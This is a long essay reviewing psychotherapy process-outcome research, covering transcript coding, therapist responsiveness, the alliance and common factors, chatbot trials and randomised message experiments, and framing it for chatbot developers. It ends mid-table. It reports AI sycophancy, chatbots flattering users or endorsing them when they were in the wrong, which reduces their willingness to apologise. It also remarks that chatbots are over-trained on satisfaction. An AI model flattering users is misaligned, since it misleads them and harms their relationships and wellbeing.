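Software has removed the limit on sample size. *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy* (Laricheva, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 41 papers up to 2021 that applied language-processing software to counselling conversations. The earliest dated from 2005, and 16 came from the last two years covered. About half aimed to automate the coding, and 12 tried to predict outcomes.

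One of the largest studies of symptom change took place in an English service where patients type to a human therapist in real time. The treatment is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on patients' habits of thought and behaviour. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, started from 90,934 session transcripts and analysed data from 14,899 patients. They used a trained model to sort the therapists' utterances into 24 categories. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and a similar questionnaire for anxiety before every session, and the researchers counted the patients whose scores improved by more than measurement error would explain.

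More use of CBT's techniques for change was associated with higher odds of improvement (odds ratio 1.11). If half of the patients would otherwise have improved, that ratio corresponds to 52.6% improving. More talk unrelated to therapy was associated with lower odds (0.89, or 47.1% on the same assumption). With so many patients, chance is unlikely to explain either result.

Ewbank and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the techniques help patients improve, which may well be true. The same pattern would also appear if patients who were already recovering got through more exercises, or if therapists set the exercises aside whenever a patient arrived in crisis.

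The content of therapy conversations can also be much less closely linked to clients' symptoms than to their approval. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* covers text-based counselling by human therapists, in more than 160,000 sessions according to Fierce Healthcare. What therapists did and what the conversations were about together correlated 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in their depression scores. Squaring these correlations shows that content accounts for 21% of the differences between clients in satisfaction, but under 2% of the differences in how their depression scores changed. Noise in the depression scores may explain part of the gap. A developer looking for a strong training signal in conversations like these would still find it in satisfaction,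 and chatbots are already trained too much on that signal.

A model can also predict outcomes well without containing any information about which of a therapist's statements help. *Machine learning based prediction of client distress from session recordings* (Kuo, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) predicted clients' symptoms at one session from a recording of the session before, with a correlation of 0.32. But a client who sounds hopeless this week will probably score badly next week whatever the therapist says.

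### The client's next turn

Most of these studies measure outcomes across sessions or whole treatments. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what clients say immediately after the therapist speaks, which is much closer to the effect of one reply. They analysed 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 sessions. The transcripts came from a commercial archive and covered only 37 clients, many of them over dozens of sessions.

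Language models scored each therapist utterance for empathy and for exploration, meaning questions that invite the client to go further. They also scored each client utterance for self-disclosure and nine emotions. The models scored every utterance three times, and the researchers averaged the results. To check the scores, the researchers compared a sample with ratings by trained psychology students and found good to excellent agreement, between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then used the therapist's behaviour in one turn to predict the client's next utterance, taking into account rapport in the previous session and the number of earlier sessions.

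| Client's next utterance | After one SD more empathy | After one SD more exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | +0.086 SD | +0.086 SD |
| Sadness, fear, anxiety and depression | +0.118 SD | +0.078 SD |
| Anger, contempt and disgust | +0.020 SD | −0.011 SD |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 SD | −0.041 SD |

These links are small but statistically clear. The largest, by itself, accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in what clients say next. The table shows that clients expressed more sadness and less enjoyment after an empathic remark. Chen and colleagues suggest that clients may feel safer admitting distress to someone who seems to understand, and they cite research in which clients who reveal their emotions are more likely to improve. But a developer who scored replies by the tone of the user's next message would tend to give empathic remarks lower scores.

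Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had no symptom scores, so they could not tell whether the clients who opened up got better. The students who checked the ratings were not clinicians. The archive reflects mainly Western therapy and does not record tone of voice, and 37 clients are too few to show whether empathy works differently for different people. The researchers say the method is suitable for research but not yet for clinical guidance, and that practical use would require stronger associations than they found.

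The results also depend on which model does the scoring. The researchers first used GPT-4o-mini, but its scores for fear, anxiety and depression matched the students' scores poorly, so they rescored all the emotions with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study's preprint, *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), linked rapport to reductions in distress. In the published version, that link is so weak that it depends on the choice of statistical model.

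Chen and colleagues also do not list the client's previous utterance among their predictors. Suppose that therapists respond to sadness with empathy, with a correlation of 0.3, and that sadness persists from one client utterance to the next, with a correlation of 0.4. Even if empathy had no effect, it would then correlate 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, with sadness in the next utterance, which is almost exactly the largest figure in the table. The real correlations may be lower, but the published results do not rule out this explanation.

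### Sudden gains

Some clients improve suddenly rather than gradually, and researchers also study what happened in the session just before the improvement. Tang and DeRubeis (1999), in *Sudden gains and critical sessions in cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, defined a sudden gain using the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63. The client's score had to fall by at least 7 points, and by at least a quarter of the earlier score, from one session to the next. The scores in the three sessions before the drop also had to be clearly higher than those in the three sessions after it, which excludes most drops that last only a week.

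About four in ten of the clients studied had a sudden gain between one session and the next, and that gain made up more than half of those clients' total improvement. Raters compared the session just before the gain with an earlier session of the same client, and found more signs in the later one that the client was changing a belief.

The advantages of this design are that it concentrates on large changes and compares each client only with themselves, so a generally insightful client cannot distort the result. But a client may revise a belief in Tuesday's session because something good happened on Monday, and the same event may raise the next score. Kelly, Roberts and Bottonari (2007), in *Non-treatment-related sudden gains in depression*, also found sudden gains in depressed people who were receiving no treatment.

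Identifying the decisive session still leaves open which statement in it caused the change. The sessions in Chen and colleagues' archive averaged 151 utterances, about half of them the therapist's. A researcher would therefore have about 75 therapist utterances to choose from, and the change may have come from several of them or from something the client said.

### The drug metaphor

*Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor* (Stiles and Shapiro, 1994) attacks the assumption behind the third step of a process-outcome study, the correlation. On this assumption, if interpretation is an active ingredient of therapy, clients who receive more of it should do better, just as patients do on a higher dose of an effective drug. A lack of correlation across clients between the amount of interpretation and the outcome would then mean that interpretation is inert.

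Therapists adjust the dose to the client. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, define responsiveness as behaviour that changes with the emerging context, including what each person notices about the other. This can happen over months, as when a therapist chooses a treatment, or within a fraction of a second, as when a speaker draws out a word until the listener looks up. They contrast it with "ballistic" action, which runs its course like a cannonball whatever happens in the meantime. Correlating doses with outcomes makes sense only if therapists act ballistically, which none do.

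If therapists were perfectly responsive, the correlation would disappear. One client might need to hear an explanation twice and another six times. If each hears it exactly as often as needed and both recover fully, the number of explanations is unrelated to the outcome, even though neither client would have recovered without them.

Imperfect responsiveness can make a helpful technique correlate with poor outcomes. Kramer and Stiles (2015), in *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*, give the example of clients who find it hard to gain insight. Their therapists have to repeat and rephrase interpretations, and these clients may still do worse than insightful clients who needed only a few. Interpretations would then correlate with poor outcomes even if they helped everyone who received them. This might explain why interpretations correlated with good outcomes in some of the studies Kadur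 and colleagues reviewed and with poor outcomes in others.

To illustrate the reversal, suppose that without reassurance, 100 severely distressed clients would finish the week at 8 on a ten-point scale of distress, and 100 mildly distressed clients would finish at 3. Therapists reassure 80 of the severe clients and 20 of the mild ones, and reassurance lowers the distress of each client who receives it by 1 point.

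| | Reassured | Not reassured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe clients | 7 (80 people) | 8 (20 people) | −1 |
| Mild clients | 2 (20 people) | 3 (80 people) | −1 |
| Everyone | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2 |

Reassurance helps in both rows, but the reassured clients still end up 2 points more distressed on average than the others, because most of them were severely distressed to begin with. Without reassurance, their distress would have averaged 7.0.

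There is good evidence that therapists adjust in this way. In one study that Kadur and colleagues reviewed, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance, their bond and agreement with the client, was weak. It is more plausible that the therapists noticed a session was going badly and tried to rescue it than that their support damaged the relationship, which is what the same result would suggest in a drug trial.

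Stiles and colleagues reprint an example of such a rescue. A therapist suggests to Rhoda, a young student with anorexia, that her mother's absence from home is an overreaction, much like Rhoda's own refusal to eat. Rhoda falls silent, then moves the conversation to her mother. The therapist stumbles over a few words and changes approach, in effect agreeing that Rhoda has been carrying too much responsibility. A rater would code that statement as support, but the therapist made it because the interpretation had failed.

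Miner, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy timing, responsiveness, and consistency*, tested statistically whether changes in 16 features of the patient's language preceded changes in the therapist's, using 73 sessions at American college clinics. The most common pattern, in 12 therapist-patient pairs, was that therapists slowed down when their patients sped up, or the reverse. The study found only 303 of 18,688 possible links, but nearly every pair had its own combination of them, so there is no standard adjustment that researchers could subtract.

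The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, rated 845,953 statements by 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Therapists tended to show less empathy to those of their clients who started with worse symptoms. A simple comparison of final scores would therefore make empathy look more helpful than it is.

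### Three ways around the problem

In *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations*, Stiles (1994) reports that two critics, Silberschatz and Sechrest, replied to him and Shapiro that the difficulty was technical, not fundamental. Silberschatz proposed using more complex measures. For example, raters can judge whether a statement was right for this client at this moment, instead of only recording its type. Kramer and Stiles agree that such evaluative measures capture some of the therapist's responsiveness, and they suggest this is one reason ratings of alliance or empathy predict outcomes better than counts of techniques do. But a rater who sees the client brighten afterwards may call the statement appropriate for that reason. A developer also learns little about what to write from the finding that appropriate statements help.

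**Adjusting for the client's earlier state** means comparing severe clients with severe clients and mild with mild. In the table above, this gives the correct answer of −1, but it requires an accurate measure of severity. If the questionnaire put one client in five in the wrong group, reassured clients within each group would still appear 1.2 points more distressed than the others. The adjustment would have removed only 0.8 points of a 3-point bias. Therapists respond to a trembling voice or a missed appointment as well as to symptoms, and no questionnaire will capture everything they notice.

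Analysing the change in distress instead of the final level doesn't reliably help either. It gives the right answer if clients' distress would stay the same without reassurance. But people who start out very distressed often improve by themselves. Suppose the severe clients had started the week at 10 and would have fallen to 8 without reassurance, while the mild ones would have stayed at 3. The reassured clients would then improve by 2.6 points on average and the others by 0.4, which would make reassurance seem more than twice as effective as it is.

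**Within-client analysis** compares each client's sessions or turns with that same client's other sessions or turns. This is much better than comparing clients with one another, because it removes every lasting difference between people, including those nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues did this by standardising all their measures within each client. But how a person is doing still varies from week to week and minute to minute, and therapists respond to that too. If the rows of the table were one client's bad and good weeks instead of severe and mild clients, reassurance would look just as harmful.

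Zhang and colleagues similarly compared therapists with each other, and then compared clients of the same therapist. Therapists who asked more open questions and offered more reflections had clients who improved more. But the clients with whom a therapist used these skills more did no better than that therapist's other clients. The skills may help, but each therapist may already give every client roughly the amount they need. Or therapists who ask many questions may be better in some other way that the software did not measure.

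Experiments break the link between the client's state and what the client hears. Kramer and Stiles argue that responsiveness still seriously impairs randomised trials of psychotherapy, because any two minutes of the same therapy differ far more than two tablets of the same drug. This seems too strong. A trial that randomly assigns clients to two therapies still fairly tests which one leaves them better off, since responding to clients is part of each therapy. But like any comparison of two policies, it cannot show which statements made the difference.

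Their other argument, which applies more directly to single replies, is that therapists notice when a client is getting worse and change course, which tends to even out the results of different treatments. A chatbot may do the same. Suppose a clumsy reply lowers a user's mood by 0.1 SD, the user answers sharply, and the chatbot's next few replies repair most of the damage, leaving a loss of 0.02 SD by the next evening. The remaining effect is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people as detecting the original one.

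Researchers can randomize what a chatbot says next, which would be hard to do with a human therapist. But random assignment ignores what each person needs, so the chatbot will sometimes reassure people who don't need it. The average effect may therefore be smaller than the effect on the people a therapist would have chosen to reassure. If the experimenter records each person's state before randomizing the reply, they can estimate the effect on severely distressed people separately.

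## Alliance and common factors in psychotherapy

Many psychotherapy researchers think clients get better mainly because of *common factors*, which all therapies share, such as a trusting relationship, hope and a believable explanation of the problem. They therefore think that coding therapists' statements is the wrong way to find out what helps. If they are right, any particular statement may account for little of a client's improvement.

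### The common-factors position

Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, trace the idea of common factors to the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig. In 1936 he observed that therapies with very different theories produced similar results, and suggested that they worked through what they had in common. He compared the therapies to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who the Dodo says have all won and must all have prizes. Researchers still use the name "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that therapies do equally well.

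In 1961 Jerome Frank named four ingredients that psychotherapies share: a working relationship, a rationale that makes the treatment credible, a structured procedure or ritual, and a healing setting. Bruce Wampold's contextual model is the most developed version of this idea today. In this model, client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then works in three ways. The client has a relationship with someone caring, which matters most to people who have few such relationships. The explanation and plan give the client hope. The techniques lead the client to do something healthy, such as seeing friends or questioning a harsh thought.

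Wampold accepts that techniques can be useful but denies that they work by repairing the particular defect each theory describes. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* likewise treats common factors as dependent on some credible technique, since a therapist can't inspire hope in a treatment without offering one. Laska (2014) presents the common-factors view as an addition to research on specific treatments and argues for integrating the two.

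The main evidence is that trials comparing two therapies often find little difference. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses of such trials, and a few of their results are below. A positive number means the first therapy did better. Befriending is friendly conversation without therapeutic techniques. In EMDR, patients recall a trauma while following a moving object with their eyes.

| Comparison | Condition | Comparisons pooled | Difference | Statistically significant? |
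|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT and other therapies | Depression | 41 | −0.01 SD | No |
| CBT and supportive therapy | Depression | 16 | 0.10 SD | No |
| Non-directive supportive therapy and other therapies | Depression | 30 | −0.20 SD | Yes |
| Befriending and other therapies | Psychosis | 11 | −0.37 SD | Yes |
| CBT and EMDR | Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 11 | −0.43 SD | Yes |

The first two rows fit the Dodo bird verdict, but the other three do not. Defenders of the verdict reply that researchers sometimes compare their favourite therapy with one that nobody intended to work. This could explain the result for befriending but not the one for EMDR, because both treatments in that row were intended to work. Defenders also point to researchers' loyalties. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preference for a therapy and how well it did.

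The studies behind the first two rows are also weaker than they look. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that patients with depression would notice a difference of about 0.24 SD between two treatments, and that a trial needs 548 patients to detect it. The trials comparing CBT with another therapy for depression averaged 52 patients, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 SD or more. Pooling trials helps only if they are sound, and most trials of therapy for depression have a considerable risk of bias.

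Even if all therapies were equally good, they might work in different ways. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and an improvement in any one of these can spread to the rest. One client may recover by questioning her thoughts and another by mending his marriage. Their scores would look the same, although different statements from their therapists had helped them.

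A popular pie chart from 1992 attributes 30% of clients' improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to life outside therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues say these percentages have no empirical basis. They also warn against relying on their own earlier estimate, which attributed 17% of improvement to specific techniques, because many of the underlying trials were weak and the researchers' loyalties influenced the results.

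### Taking therapies apart

Component trials address the question more directly. In a *dismantling* trial, one group receives a full therapy and another receives the same therapy with one ingredient removed. In an *additive* trial, one group receives an extra ingredient. Because researchers assign participants to the groups at random, a difference in outcome shows that the ingredient had an effect.

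The first meta-analysis of such trials, with 27 studies, found no significant differences. A later one, with 66 studies, found no significant difference from removing an ingredient but a small benefit from adding one. The most recent one that Cuijpers and colleagues describe covers 16 studies of depression and found that the full treatments did better than the reduced ones by 0.21 SD.

These trials were also far too small. Only one of the 16 had at least a fifth of the participants needed to detect the effect of a component. That trial found that adding training in regulating emotions to CBT helped. Three others found that work on clients' thoughts helped more when combined with behavioural activation, in which clients plan rewarding activities. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias, so the 0.21 is a rough figure. Averaging across components may also hide a few that matter a lot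 among many that do nothing.

If 0.21 SD is about right, it is still the effect of a whole ingredient rather than a single statement. If the ingredient takes up four sessions, and each has about 75 therapist utterances, as in the archive that Chen and colleagues studied, the average contribution is 0.21 / 300, or 0.0007 SD per utterance. This is smaller than the 0.001 SD used earlier as a plausible average for a chatbot's replies.

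### How strongly alliance predicts outcome

The most studied common factor is the *therapeutic alliance*, the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Clients usually rate it on a questionnaire with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same, 0.275, in the 23 studies of therapy over the internet. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation.

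A correlation of 0.278 means that alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance. The link is modest but consistent, given that the studies used 39 different alliance measures and that the best-established of these share less than half of their variance.

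The 8% is the share of the variance in outcomes between clients that alliance explains, not the share of a client's improvement that is due to the relationship. If every therapist were equally warm and every client felt equally understood, alliance would explain none of the variance, even if nobody would have recovered without it. The 8% could therefore understate how much the relationship contributes to recovery. It could also overstate it, because people who get on easily with a therapist may also get on with friends and family, and might have recovered without therapy.

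### Whether improvement comes first

Clients who are already feeling better may also think more highly of their therapist, so alliance may predict outcome partly because it measures improvement that has already happened. Alliance early in treatment explains only about 5% of the variance in outcome, possibly because early ratings reflect less of this improvement than later ones do.

Measuring alliance very early makes it less likely that earlier improvement explains its link with outcome, because hardly anyone improves much in one session. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, a study of patients with PTSD, found that alliance ratings after the first session predicted symptoms at the last one, even after adjustment for initial severity. Therapists' ratings predicted symptoms somewhat better than patients' ratings did. But therapists may simply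 recognise after one session which patients are likely to do well.

A better test follows the same clients from session to session. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed data on the first seven sessions from 17 datasets, with 5,350 participants in nine countries. Clients typically rated alliance at the end of a session and symptoms at the beginning of the next. The researchers could therefore test whether a client's symptoms were milder than usual in the week after a session with a better alliance than usual *for that client*.

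A stronger alliance was followed by milder symptoms, and clients who arrived with milder symptoms left with a better alliance. The researchers describe alliance and improvement as reinforcing each other. The review *Therapeutic Alliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy in Child and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a smaller body of research on adolescents with depression, early alliance influenced later symptoms but not the other way round.

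This is the best observational evidence that alliance matters, but like other within-client comparisons it can't rule out a hidden cause that changes from week to week. Cuijpers and colleagues make this objection to all such studies. In their view, nobody has shown that any factor, common or specific, causes recovery. Showing this would require experiments, a convincing theory, and evidence that the factor changes before the client improves, that a larger dose has a larger effect, and that other explanations can be ruled out.

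Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, came closer than most to isolating the effect of the alliance. They used a trial that had randomly assigned 308 people with early psychosis to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. They used an instrumental-variable analysis, the method described earlier for estimating the effect of a chatbot's warmth, to try to account for the possibility that people who form good alliances would have done well anyway. They concluded that therapy helped when the alliance was good and harmed when it was poor. But nobody randomised the alliance itself, so the result depends on assumptions that the trial could not test.

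### How much depends on the therapist

Some therapists consistently get better results than others. Simply Psychology's *Are All Psychological Therapies Equally Effective?* reports that differences between therapists account for 3–8% of the variance in outcomes. The square root of that share is the standard deviation between therapists, so a therapist who is better than about five in six colleagues would have clients who end up 0.17 to 0.28 SD better than an average therapist's clients.

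That difference covers everything the therapist says over a whole treatment, as well as tone of voice, timing and the choice of exercises. Ten sessions of 75 utterances make 750, so even the upper figure averages less than 0.0004 SD per utterance. Comparing a good therapist with an average one is more useful to a developer than comparing therapy with no therapy, because the developer is similarly comparing one reply with another.

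Miner and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know what the best therapists do differently. Simply Psychology lists interpersonal skill, deliberate practice and doubt about one's own professional ability, but none of these is specific wording that a chatbot could copy from them.

### Dividing a relationship into replies

Flückiger and colleagues write in their 2018 synthesis that a rater can identify a single statement as empathic but not as "the alliance", because alliance develops over an exchange and is not the result of any one intervention. This is a problem for studying single replies.

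Their example comes from the fifth session of CBT with an anxious man who is supposed to keep a diary of his thoughts. He wants the therapist, as the expert, to tell him what to do, and he calls the diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist agrees that it is hard work and remarks on the man's humour. The man starts to talk about how wild he was before he married, and admits he is afraid of looking honestly at that side of himself. After a ten-second pause, the therapist asks whether his wife is reading the diary. The man says he had thought of discussing it with her but isn't sure he should.

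The therapist's question about his wife brings out what may be the real obstacle. But the man might have brushed it off if the therapist had asked it at the start, and the conversation might never have reached it if the therapist had defended the diary. So it makes little sense to credit the question with a percentage of the progress.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot first takes a user's complaint seriously and later asks a difficult question. The user answers frankly only if the chatbot does both, and a frank answer raises their mood by 0.2 SD. Each reply therefore has an effect of 0.2 SD if the chatbot also sends the other, and none if it doesn't. When the chatbot sends both, adding their effects gives 0.4 SD, twice the total benefit.

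The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing such joint gains, gives each reply 0.1 SD here. These shares add up to the total gain, but they don't measure either reply's effect in a particular conversation. An experiment on one reply would find an effect of 0.1 SD only if the chatbot sent the other one half the time.

The common-factors position is therefore a strong objection to asking how much of a user's improvement belongs to one reply, which may have no answer. It is a weak objection to asking whether the user would have felt better after reply A than after reply B, given what came before and what the chatbot usually does next. That question has an answer however much the replies depend on each other, and it is the only one of the two that a developer choosing between replies needs to answer.

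### Ruptures and repairs

In a text conversation, alliance can come only from messages, and some of them probably matter far more than the average. Therapists call a breakdown in the bond or in the agreement about goals a *rupture*, and its mending a *repair*. In the previous section, Rhoda's silence after her therapist's interpretation was a small rupture, and the therapist changed approach to try to repair it. Flückiger and colleagues quote Freud, who wrote that even his most brilliant results could suddenly disappear if his personal relation with the patient was disturbed. They agree that an observer can readily identify a sequence that strengthens or disrupts the alliance, but a sequence is more than a single response.

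If alliance and symptoms reinforce each other, an early rupture could matter more than a late one. A client who leaves the second session feeling misunderstood may arrive at the third feeling worse, find the therapist even less helpful and stop coming. A chatbot user can leave more easily, by closing the app.

Accounts of ruptures in the alliance are weak evidence about the effect of particular statements. Someone who knows that the client came back and recovered can easily credit one sentence with saving the treatment, whether or not it did. Clients who let a therapist repair a rupture may also be easier to help than those who leave. Comparing repaired with unrepaired ruptures would then make the repair look more effective than it was.

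For chatbots, the idea is most useful for deciding where to experiment. When a user writes "that's not what I meant", the next reply may matter more than most, and the developer's system can detect the message before choosing that reply. The system could then choose at random whether the chatbot asks what it misunderstood or apologises and offers a new interpretation. Both replies are reasonable, so the experiment would be fairly easy to justify.

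### Alliance with chatbots

Users give chatbots high alliance scores. A 2026 review of reviews, *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, reports an average of about 3.4 out of 5, and 3.8 for the items about the bond, which is close to the scores for CBT with a human therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a similar result for the chatbot Therabot.

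These scores may not mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a therapist. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 anxious or depressed users of the chatbot Wysa within five days after they installed it. The average alliance score was already 3.64, and the average bond score was 3.98. The alliance score was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the chatbot had probably stopped using it. Bonds may form very quickly with a program that is always available and never gives impatient replies. A questionnaire written for relationships that last months may also measure little more than a good first impression when people fill it in after a few days.

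The largest test of whether alliance with a chatbot matters is a 2026 trial in JAMA Network Open, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with the chatbot Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. The Kai group ended about 2.2 points lower than either of the other groups on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire. Its depression scores were 2.0 points lower than those of the waiting-list group. PTSD symptoms did not differ between the groups.

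*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second article by the team, gives the averages behind such differences for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 points in both the group therapy and waiting-list groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other groups getting worse. In *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), Shoshani said that the study took place during a long period of national stress, so Kai may have done more to keep anxiety from rising than to reduce it. Oddly, group therapy did no better than the waiting list against anxiety. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, and studies tend to find better results for treatments the researchers prefer.

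The team measured alliance by asking students to rate Kai's warmth, empathy and professionalism on 15 items adapted from a scale for human counsellors. They then fitted a statistical model in which alliance leads students to use Kai more, and more use reduces their symptoms. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports standardised coefficients of 0.31 from alliance to use, −0.58 from use to symptoms, and −0.18 for the whole path. This version is almost certainly right, because 0.31 × −0.58 is −0.18, although the study's abstract reads as if the −0.58 linked alliance directly to improvement.

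The model does not show that alliance caused the improvement. The researchers randomised access to Kai, and students on the waiting list had no relationship with Kai to rate. The analysis of alliance therefore uses differences among the 336 students in the Kai group, and random assignment does not make those students comparable with each other.

The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), schedules the ratings of Kai only at three months, together with the final symptom questionnaires. By then the students had already sent the messages that alliance was supposed to have encouraged. The same three correlations would also appear if students who began to feel better in the third week kept writing and then, in the twelfth, rated Kai warmly out of gratitude.

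The link between use and improvement is uncertain too. In the second article, students who sent more messages had lower anxiety at the end, even after adjustment for their initial anxiety. But people tend to stop using a program that isn't helping them. The team also tested whether the program lowered anxiety through use, but calls this analysis exploratory because it was planned only after the trial.

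If the whole benefit is real, each reply's share is again tiny. An advantage of about 2.1 points on the anxiety scale is roughly 0.43 SD, and students sent an average of 221 messages. If each message got one reply, the average benefit is about 0.002 SD per reply. By Lehr's formula, an experiment to detect that effect would need about 4 million people per group.

Testing alliance itself would take far fewer people. Cuijpers and colleagues describe an experiment in which some therapists could actively strengthen the alliance while others only keep it steady, which they consider ethically difficult but not impossible. It would be easier with a chatbot. Two versions could offer the same exercises, and one could also check regularly that the user agrees with the goal. Researchers would measure alliance in the second week and symptoms in the twelfth. If users of the version with the checks did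 better, the checks would have helped, but perhaps only by leading them to choose more suitable exercises.

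## Experiments that randomise single messages

Records of therapy are hard to interpret because therapists reassure the clients who seem to need it. An automated system can instead randomise who receives a message. Several research teams have done this and then measured what people did, intended or felt.

### A message about crisis services

On Koko, an online peer-support service, users post short descriptions of stressful situations, and other users help them see those situations differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether an automated exchange could get more Koko users in crisis to contact a crisis service. Morris co-founded Koko.

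In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its app. Software looked for posts that suggested a risk of serious physical harm, with human moderators helping in uncertain cases. The trial covers the 1,580 people who wrote such a post.

All of them saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using the app. In the treatment group, a bot asked people how likely they were to use the services. About a fifth answered "very likely" and also carried on as usual. The rest could choose from a menu of common worries and read two or three sentences about each. People who feared that a helpline would send the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

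Five hours later, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. The median response came about 11 hours after the person had seen the list. In the treatment group 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group, or about one extra person in every eleven. This is a relative increase of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be much smaller.

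The trial measured the combined effect of the two things that followed the list, a question about people's intentions and information about their worries. It didn't measure the effect of giving people a helpline number, because both groups saw the list. People who read about more of the worries were no more likely to use a service, so the question alone may have made the difference, by getting people to think seriously about calling.

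Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the shares who used one would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The researchers also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result, but this method can only use what Koko had recorded about people beforehand.

The bot let people say that the software had misread their post, and 281 did. Yet 41% of those who later answered the follow-up said they had tried a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had denied a real crisis. Some people may also have said yes after only tapping a link. The treatment group may have felt more pressure to say yes, because the bot had already asked about their intentions.

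In the follow-up, nearly three quarters of respondents said the bot had done a good job of helping, with no significant difference between the groups. A developer who looked only at these answers would have missed the difference in reported use of crisis services.

### Intending to call and calling

A Dutch trial inspired by the one at Koko measured intentions and behaviour separately. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes 1,222 visitors to the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact it. Everyone first answered a question about what held them back. Half then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other half read general advice. At the end, people chose between a button that led to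 the helpline and one that closed the page.

Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% chose the helpline after the tailored message and 35.7% after the general advice. Chance could easily explain this difference, and the confidence interval makes an increase as large as Koko's unlikely. But people who had read the tailored message rated themselves about 0.2 SD more likely to contact the helpline later, so measuring only intentions would have made the message look effective.

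The two trials may not contradict each other. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about what was holding them back, but in the Koko trial only the treatment group did. If thinking about this is what helps, the Koko trial would show a difference between its groups and the Dutch trial would not. Timing could also explain the different results, because the Dutch button recorded only an immediate decision, while Koko's question covered several hours. The Dutch helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether people called the next day, as more of them said they might.

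Neither trial measured whether people felt better. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* and found that contact with telephone and text crisis lines was consistently associated with lower distress and fewer suicidal thoughts, mostly in the short term. Many of these studies compare callers at the start and end of the same call, so part of the improvement might have happened without the call. A call to a helpline is probably a good outcome for someone at risk, but how much it helps is still uncertain.

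### Flattering replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict with someone. The researchers had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a disapproving chatbot.

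Immediately afterwards, participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after flattery minus the average after disapproval.

| Conflict | Participants | What the researchers varied | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
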